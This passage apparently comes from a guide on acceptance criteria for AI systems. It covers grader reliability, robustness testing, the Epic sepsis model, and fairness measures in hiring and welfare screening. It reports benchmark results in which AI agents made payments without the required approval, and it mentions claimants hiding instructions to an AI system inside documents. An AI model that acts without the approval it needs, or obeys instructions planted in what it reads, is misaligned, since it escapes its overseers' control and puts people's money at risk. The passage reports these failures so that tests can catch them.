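Severity grades can change which system looks best. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five language models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained invented material, most often a reference that the researchers could not verify, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. The models' overall rates of invention ranged from 73% to 100%. Their rates of treatment-changing errors ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no difference between any two models on this measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing a model by its overall rate would therefore have mostly meant choosing the one with the best references.

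These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because 45 of the questions deliberately included something that does not exist, such as a made-up bracket system. Allaf and Ozcan also devised the severity grades themselves, after their main analysis. An organisation should have people who understand the consequences of errors define its grades before the test. In the benefits agency's letters, a wrong appeal deadline would be a major error and a misspelt street name probably a minor one.

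### When graders disagree

Suppose two clinicians each read the same 100 notes and flag those with a major error.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 notes, so raw agreement is 80%. However, two people who each flagged 20 notes at random would also agree on most of them, because both would leave most notes alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

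κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of notes on which the clinicians agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Both clinicians would flag a note by chance 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and neither would flag it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

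Disagreement on this scale can decide whether a system passes. If at most 15% of notes may contain major errors, the system passes when both clinicians must flag a note for it to count (10%) but fails when one flag is enough (30%). Grading more notes would not resolve this, because the uncertainty comes from the graders. The organisation needs to set a rule for disagreements before the test, and if agreement is low, it should improve the grading guide before relying on the result.

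A written guide seems to help. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade the importance of details without one, kappa was 0.177. With a guide it was 0.662, but that test also used different models and a larger set of details.

Kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. If two graders each flag two of 100 claims and have one in common, kappa is 0.49. If they have none in common, kappa falls slightly below zero, while raw agreement only drops from 98% to 96%. Organisations should therefore report the counts alongside kappa.

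### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more text than people can practically read. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues used them to check 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The model calls cost about $530. The graders confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. These errors included examinations recorded for telephone consultations.

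That percentage depends heavily on the graders' instructions. The researchers had told the models to reject a suspected error whenever they could defend doing so. For 115 of the notes, they then told one model to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

| Grader | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 54.8% |
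| Both, with a third model settling splits | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 96.5% |

None of these is the true error rate, so a pass mark of "errors in at most 30% of notes" means little unless it specifies the grader and the grader's instructions. A buyer who receives an error rate from a supplier should ask what grader and instructions produced it.

#### Known biases

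When a model compares two texts, their order can affect its choice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders, using about 541,000 judgements. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated a comparison, but it chose the text in one position about 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. Repeating a test cannot reveal a bias that is the same every time.

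Length can also affect the verdict, but the direction varies. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models favoured padded answers over the shorter versions, while Claude favoured the shorter ones. Models also tend to favour their own work, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found for models that handle both images and text. Using a different model as the grader may not remove this bias entirely, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that graders favour text familiar to them, whichever model wrote it.

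When models grade summaries, their most serious weakness is that they often overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues gave graders pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Counting ties as half, eight grader designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. A missing fact leaves no text for the grader to examine, so the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

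A grader like this would badly understate the problem. If 30 of 100 notes had an omission, it would flag about 11 of those and four of the others, for a total of 15. An organisation that knows both rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (share caught − false flag rate)

In the example, (0.154 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062) = 0.30. But the correction works only if both rates hold for the organisation's own texts. Fox and colleagues found that their thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

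#### Checking the grader against people

Before relying on a model's verdicts, an organisation should have people grade a random sample of the same texts without seeing those verdicts. It can then calculate kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and the model's sensitivity and specificity for major errors. Raw agreement is not enough. Norman and colleagues found that on one widely used benchmark, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They also recommend swapping the order of texts, repeating each judgement at least three times and testing on more than one kind of task. In their tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on a benchmark of human preferences but 20th on one of factual correctness. They ran these tests in spring 2026 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so newer models may do better.

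The sample must include texts that the model passed. In *One note in three*, two clinicians confirmed 32 of the 33 errors they examined from the final count. They also judged that all 13 of the suspected errors the models had rejected were genuine. The final count may therefore be too low, but the clinicians may also have tended to accept whatever the researchers showed them. Adding correct passages and seeded errors, such as a changed dose or a deleted allergy, would help distinguish between these explanations.

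A model's scores should also be compared with people's scores, because a model can rank texts much as people do and still mark them all lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that language models score essays lower than people do. If people set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 based on their own scores, it would be harder to reach when such a model does the grading.

### How Ontario scored AI scribes

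The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines a tender in which the accuracy of the text hardly counted. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors for doctors and other health professionals to buy from. Vendors first declared that they met the mandatory requirements, and the agency then scored them out of 530.

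| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security, including outside assessments | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Contract terms | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
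| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

Approval required 371 points, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could score zero for accuracy, bias controls and security and still earn up to 407 points. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else to be approved.

In the accuracy test, each vendor produced notes from two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 approved systems made errors. Nine invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note. If recording the wrong drug counts as a major error, a rule against major errors would have excluded at least 12 of the approved systems.

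Two recordings can expose errors but are far too few to estimate how often errors occur. The vendors also produced the notes offline, with no live demonstration. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor warned that the vendors could have processed each recording several times, which would have let them submit the best result.

The auditor recommended heavier weights for accuracy, bias, security and privacy, as well as minimum scores for each. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together were appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI tenders, but said they were meant to emphasise security and privacy and did not mention accuracy. A minimum score for accuracy would matter more than a moderately heavier weight, because even if accuracy counted for 20% of the points, a vendor that scored zero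 on it could still reach the 70% needed for approval.

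## How is robustness tested, and which failures are unacceptable?

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those of the main test. Testing an AI scribe on 200 clear recordings, instead of Ontario's two, would still not show how well it works in a noisy room or with an unfamiliar accent. People use "robustness" for three things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another, so each needs its own criterion.

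| What changes | Example | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Place or period | Images come from another scanner | Sensitivity falls by no more than three percentage points and stays at or above 85% |
| Ordinary noise or wording | A form uses another date format | At least 98% of outputs stay the same, and accuracy falls by no more than one point |
| Deliberate manipulation | A claimant hides instructions to the system in a document | In 20 working days, testers with a stated level of access cannot get a payment released without approval |

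### Moving to a new place or period

The scanner criterion needs both its 85% minimum and its limit on how many points a system may lose. A system that starts at 86% could lose only two points and still fall below the minimum. One that starts at 97% could lose ten points and stay above it, though a loss that large suggests something is wrong.

Showing that a loss is small takes many cases. Suppose the true sensitivity is 88% on both scanners. With 400 diseased patients per scanner, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.5 points either way, so the test could not rule out a loss of more than three points. Ruling that out would take about 900 diseased patients per scanner. If each patient were imaged on both scanners, and the system's results differed between scanners for 6% of them, about 260 patients would be enough.

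#### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

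The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Only about 12% of those alerts were right, so clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

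The difference came from the definition of sepsis as well as the new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients who clinicians already suspect have sepsis. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted.

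Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a nine-hospital comparison in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

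#### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022 that replaced the regression model with a set of decision trees and let each hospital system train the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each trained it locally.

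| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. However, a hospital can't just copy another's cut-off. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A criterion that required at least 20% precision at 60% sensitivity would clearly exclude Michigan. MetroHealth would pass on its observed precision but fail if the lower confidence bound, 19%, had to reach 20%.

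The last row of the table concerns patients the researchers left out, on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. If we count them as missed, Michigan's sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42%.

Alert burden also remains a problem. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025.

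In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing its scores to clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. Under the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure includes many people who went home from the emergency department, who are probably easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

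A silent trial like this is a good acceptance test for a new site, because it uses the site's own patients and cannot affect their care. The criterion should fix the definition of a case, the patients to include and the method for choosing the cut-off. Passing the trial gives little evidence of how the model will perform in later years. Dutta and colleagues found no decline, but they followed the model for less than six months.

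### Ordinary noise and rewording

To test robustness to noise, testers alter ordinary cases in ways that should not change the answer. For the claims system, they might tilt a scanned form or swap the date format. They can then measure whether accuracy holds, or whether individual outputs stay the same, often called stability. Suppose a new date format makes 50 correct decisions wrong and 50 wrong decisions right in a test of 1,000 claims. Accuracy is unchanged, but 100 claimants get a different decision because of the date format. The criterion in the first table therefore sets limits for both accuracy and stability.

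Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the robustness of agents built on 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They reworded each instruction in five ways, renamed data fields, changed formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with failing tools and new formats, but many remained sensitive to rewording. For example, an agent might complete "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". A buyer who tests only for technical faults could therefore miss a weakness that ordinary users will soon find.

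Rabanser and colleagues score robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. This ratio should not be the only acceptance criterion, because a fall from 50% to 45% and a fall from 90% to 81% both score 0.90.

### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers search for the worst possible input, which random noise rarely produces. They can also retry. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low average failure rate in ordinary tests, or even in a fixed set of attacks, is therefore weak evidence of security.

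A criterion for resistance to manipulation has to state what the testers may see and change, how long they have, and what counts as a successful attack. The result applies only to attackers with similar skill and access. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their tests, so a high score on their robustness measure is no evidence that an agent will ignore malicious instructions in a document.

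The draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, addresses threats including inputs designed to cause mistakes and attempts to corrupt training data, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

### What the standards ask for

The most detailed public text on robustness is 24029-3, a draft international standard for neural networks that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December. It separates conditions within a system's intended use from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is within the intended use, but Austrian German is outside it. The provider can still test the system on Austrian German to show users what to expect, without committing to support it.

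Under the draft, a provider would have to:

- list the disturbances the system should withstand, and justify a threshold for each robustness measure
- test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
- repeat the tests during use, more often where the risk is higher

Combinations of conditions matter because a system may work in poor light or with a dirty lens, but fail when both occur together. The draft also recommends rechecking the thresholds when a provider moves a network to different hardware, since changes in numerical precision can alter its outputs. Like Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the draft leaves the threshold values for the provider to set.

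The European work is at an earlier stage. CEN began a separate draft on robustness, Part 5 of the 18229 series, on 4 August 2026, and its public listing gives no requirements. Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to the former joint draft on accuracy and robustness. JRC expects the standard to cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for clear requirements that let providers choose the disturbances, tests, metrics and thresholds. A provider could then leave out the disturbance its system handles worst, so a deployer should compare the provider's list of disturbances with conditions in its own workplace.

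### Success over repeated runs

An AI agent can succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats the task under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its runs are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of eight successes in a row. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need a success rate of 98.7% per run.

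Two agents can both average a 90% success rate and still differ in consistency. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If each task is run eight times, the first agent will succeed in all eight runs on 43% of tasks, and the second on 90%.

Two 2026 benchmarks measured both figures. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models 50 simulated banking tasks. Half were each given as a single assignment, and in the other half a simulated colleague could change the instructions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and counted a run as a failure if it left a wrong, missing or extra change in the records.

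| Benchmark | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Tasks with success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-World, single assignment | GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 55% | 32% |
| Bank-World, single assignment | Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 38.5% | 0% |
| Bank-World, with colleague | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 44% | 8% |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
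| Thinkingbox-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Sol solved eight of the 25 single-assignment tasks (32%) in all eight runs and never solved five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all eight runs on less than 1% of them. An organisation could use such results to restrict an agent to tasks it does reliably, but eight runs are too few to identify those tasks with confidence, because eight successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

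Buyers should also ask whether a supplier is quoting the share of tasks an agent solved at least once. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once, eight times the share it solved in every run.

#### Which figure should carry the pass mark?

The average success rate is the right measure when the total number of failures matters most. An agent that handles 10,000 claims once each at a 90% rate fails on about 1,000 of them, however those failures are distributed. The average also suits a drafting tool whose user checks every draft and can ask for another.

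The pass mark should apply to the all-runs figure when a task recurs and every run has to work, as with reconciling payments each night. The number of runs should match the use, so an agent that prepares a monthly payroll might need to succeed 12 times out of 12. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts unattended.

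A consistency score cannot replace either figure. Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², which equals 1 for both an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails.

### Setting limits by severity

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. In nine of the Bank-World tasks with a simulated colleague, Rupawalla checked whether agents had approval for the payments they made.

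| Model | Average score on all 25 tasks with a colleague | Attempts that broke the approval rules, out of those that made a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 | 11 of 61 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.51 | 17 of 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.44 | 13 of 63 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.43 | 0 of 67 |

An attempt that breaks the approval rules scores zero on the benchmark. Grok was the only model that never broke them, yet it had the lowest average score. An organisation that chose by average score would pick Opus, which made 11 payments without prior approval.

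To set better limits, an organisation can go through each action the system may take and ask what would happen if it used the wrong record or amount, acted without permission, acted twice or did not act at all. Past tests can add to this list. In one Bank-World task, for example, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees, in 27 of 32 attempts. The organisation then ranks the failures by severity and sets stricter limits for the worse ones. For an agent that writes to claimants and pays claims, the limits might look like this:

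| Failure | Severity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter misspells a street name | Minor | 2% of letters |
| Payment arrives a day late | Moderate | 0.5% of payments |
| Agent stops an eligible claimant's payment | Serious | 0.1% of claims |
| Agent pays without the required approval | Critical | One occurrence blocks release |
| Agent sends a claimant's file to a stranger | Critical | One occurrence blocks release |

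The more often a risky situation arises, the lower the acceptable failure rate in that situation. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, divide the tolerable rate of a harm by the frequency of the situation that can cause it. Suppose the agency will accept one serious error a month when claimants change their bank details. If 200 claimants do so each month, the agent may fail on 0.5% of these changes, and by the rule of three the agency would need about 600 test cases without a failure. If 2,000 do, the limit is 0.05%, and the agency would need about 6,000.

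Myers and Saigol also define each limit to cover failures of a given severity or worse. Otherwise, a car could meet the limit on unsafe distances by colliding instead.

Multiplying likelihood by severity to get a single score would have the same problem as averaging. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score this way, weighting low severity at 0.25 and high severity at 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. They rightly keep safety out of their overall average, but an organisation also needs a separate limit for each level of severity.

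#### Can an organisation insist on zero?

As the rule of three implies, no finite test can show a failure rate of zero. Myers and Saigol use one severe outcome in 10 million driving scenarios as a tolerable rate. Showing that a vehicle meets this target would take about 30 million simulated scenarios without a severe outcome. Aviation has far more experience of rare disasters, and the US regulator's target there is also above zero, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

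Zero tolerance still makes sense as a rule for responding to a failure. If the agent makes one unapproved payment in testing, the agency does not release it until someone has found and fixed the cause and run a new test. This rule suits failures that a sound system can always avoid. Zero tolerance for missed diagnoses, by contrast, would have kept IDx-DR off the market. Myers and Saigol apply zero tolerance to collisions when all other road users behave reasonably, but use tolerable rates when somebody else's behaviour may make a crash unavoidable.

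Unless the rule also sets a minimum number of tests, a provider can make its product more likely to pass by testing it less. An agent that makes an unapproved payment once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance of passing one of 3,000. Grok had no violations in 67 attempts, but its true violation rate could still be about 4%, or higher if attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

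For the worst failures, making the action impossible is therefore safer than relying on a test that found no failures. The payment system can block any transfer the agent requests without a matching approval. Myers and Saigol recommend a similar design for vehicles, in which a simpler checker enforces limits on the main system. The agency would still have to test the checker, but a rule that compares a payment with an approval is much easier to verify than a language model.

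## How large a difference between groups is too large?

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. No single number defines when a difference is too large, so an organisation has to choose what to compare and how large a difference to allow. The choice of what to compare matters because two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

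### Four measures of one system

Suppose the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly claims come from two groups of equal size, A and B. The system still flags 900 claims in total, of which 400 are ineligible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ineligible claims | 100 (2%) | 400 (8%) |
| Ineligible claims flagged | 80 | 320 |
| Eligible claims flagged | 100 | 400 |

We can calculate four measures of fairness from these counts. The false positive rate is the share of eligible claims that the system wrongly flags, or 100% minus specificity.

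| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of all claims flagged) | 180 / 5,000 = 3.6% | 720 / 5,000 = 14.4% | Ratio of 0.25 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 4,900 = 2.0% | 400 / 4,600 = 8.7% | 6.7 points |
| Sensitivity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 320 / 400 = 80% | None |
| Meaning of a flag (share of flagged claims that are ineligible) | 80 / 180 = 44% | 320 / 720 = 44% | None |

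An eligible claimant in group B is more than four times as likely to come under suspicion as one in group A, even though the system treats the groups equally by the last two measures.

Requiring a score to mean the same thing in both groups is stricter than the condition in the last row of the table. Claims with the same score must be equally likely to be ineligible in both groups, so the scores must be calibrated within each group. In this example, flagged claims are equally likely to be ineligible in both groups, but 0.4% of unflagged claims are ineligible in group A and 1.9% in group B.

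### Why the measures conflict

Let b be the share of a group's claims that are ineligible, s the sensitivity and q the precision. The system correctly flags a share s × b of the group's claims. For every correct flag there are (1 − q) / q wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of claims that are eligible, 1 − b, gives

false positive rate = s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q

The false positive rate is 0.80 × 0.0204 × 1.25 = 2.0% for group A and 0.80 × 0.0870 × 1.25 = 8.7% for group B. If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but different base rates (b), their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a system that makes no wrong flags and one that catches nobody.

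The agency could try to distribute the 500 wrong flags differently. In every row below, sensitivity is 80% in both groups and the system makes 900 flags in total.

| What the agency equalises | Wrong flags, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Precision, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a flag | 100 / 400 | 3.6% / 14.4% | 2.0% / 8.7% | 44% / 44% |
| False positive rate | 258 / 242 | 6.8% / 11.2% | 5.3% / 5.3% | 24% / 57% |
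| Selection rate | 370 / 130 | 9.0% / 9.0% | 7.6% / 2.8% | 18% / 71% |

Even a perfect system would flag 2% of group A and 8% of group B, so a system could equalise selection rates only by making mistakes. But better prediction can narrow several gaps at once. If the system made only 10 wrong flags in group A and 40 in group B, precision would be 89% in both groups and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 6.7 points to 0.7.

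The recorded rates of ineligible claims may also be wrong. If the agency investigated group B more often in the past, it would have found more of that group's ineligible claims, and its records would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

### Choosing the measure and the limit

The right measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to a stressful investigation, the false positive rate matters most, because it is an innocent person's risk of being flagged. In cancer screening, where a flag leads to treatment, a gap in sensitivity means the system misses a larger share of one group's cancers. It matters that a score means the same thing for every group when staff use it to decide how thoroughly to investigate. Comparing selection rates is useful when an organisation distrusts its records of who deserved selection, as an employer might if past managers rated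 one group unfairly.

The choice of measure is a policy decision, like the cost ratio behind a cut-off, so a named person should make it before the test and record the reasons.

Limiting only the gap between groups is not enough. In the second row of the table, the gap in false positive rates disappears partly because wrong flags in group A rise from 100 to 258. The agency could prevent this by requiring a false positive rate of at most 5% in each group as well as a gap of at most two points. If the true rate were 4% in both groups, the test would need about 2,500 eligible claims from each group to have a 90% chance of showing that the gap is within two points. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" is much easier to get, because a small test can miss even a large difference.

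### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit comes from guidelines on employee selection that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regarded a selection rate for one group that was less than four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.70, below the limit of 0.80.

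The agencies described this as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.80 did not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer could still show that its selection method was related to the job, and discrimination was still possible when the ratio was above 0.80.

In small samples, one person can change the result. If an employer hires ten of 20 men and seven of 20 women, the ratio of the lower hiring rate to the higher is 0.70, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80. If every applicant had a 50% chance of being hired, the ratio would fall below 0.80 about 46% of the time with 20 applicants in each group, but almost never with 500 in each. In very large samples, the 0.80 threshold can be too lenient. If an employer hired 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.82, although 900 fewer women than men got jobs and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

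The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the benefits example, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.25. But the rule was designed for desirable outcomes, such as being hired, and the desirable outcome here is not being flagged. Group A avoids a flag 96.4% of the time and group B 85.6%, so the ratio is 0.89, which passes comfortably.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit, including the ratios of selection rates between groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, or both.

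The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figure might help a rejected applicant bring a claim under another law.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an employer uses a tool that the law covers, so the missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Enforcement relied largely on complaints, and rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

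### Federal and European rules

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December, the Department of Justice removed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act expressly covers disparate impact in employment, so workers can still sue their employers over it.

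The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The Act does not set a maximum ratio or gap between groups. The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the project using the city's code and aggregate results.

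The model scored each application on 15 characteristics and flagged any that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements from the applicants, summon them to meetings or visit their homes. The model did not use gender or ethnic background directly, but its designers knew that other characteristics could act as proxies for them.

The original model shows how much the choice of measure matters.

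| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It rejected the second as too focused on the model's efficiency.

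But innocent applicants can face unequal risks even when the false positive shares are equal. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

#### The correction

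The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants somewhat less often than Dutch ones.

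The city then reweighted the training data. It gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less among past cases that warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that did not. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and the need for an investigation.

On the test data, the correction almost removed the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model can reduce several gaps, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But reweighting did not make this model more accurate for everyone.

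#### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, but each was about as likely to find a problem as under the old process.

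Poor calibration is one likely reason for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. Lighthouse Reports suggests a higher cut-off could have solved this problem, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare it with caseworkers on the same applications. Sending a random share of applications through the old process would have preserved that comparison.

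In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the system. It had found new biases, and the model had not delivered the promised efficiency. The city had good grounds to stop before adopting the system permanently because it had specified its goals and tested whether the system met them.

### Facial search in UK police databases

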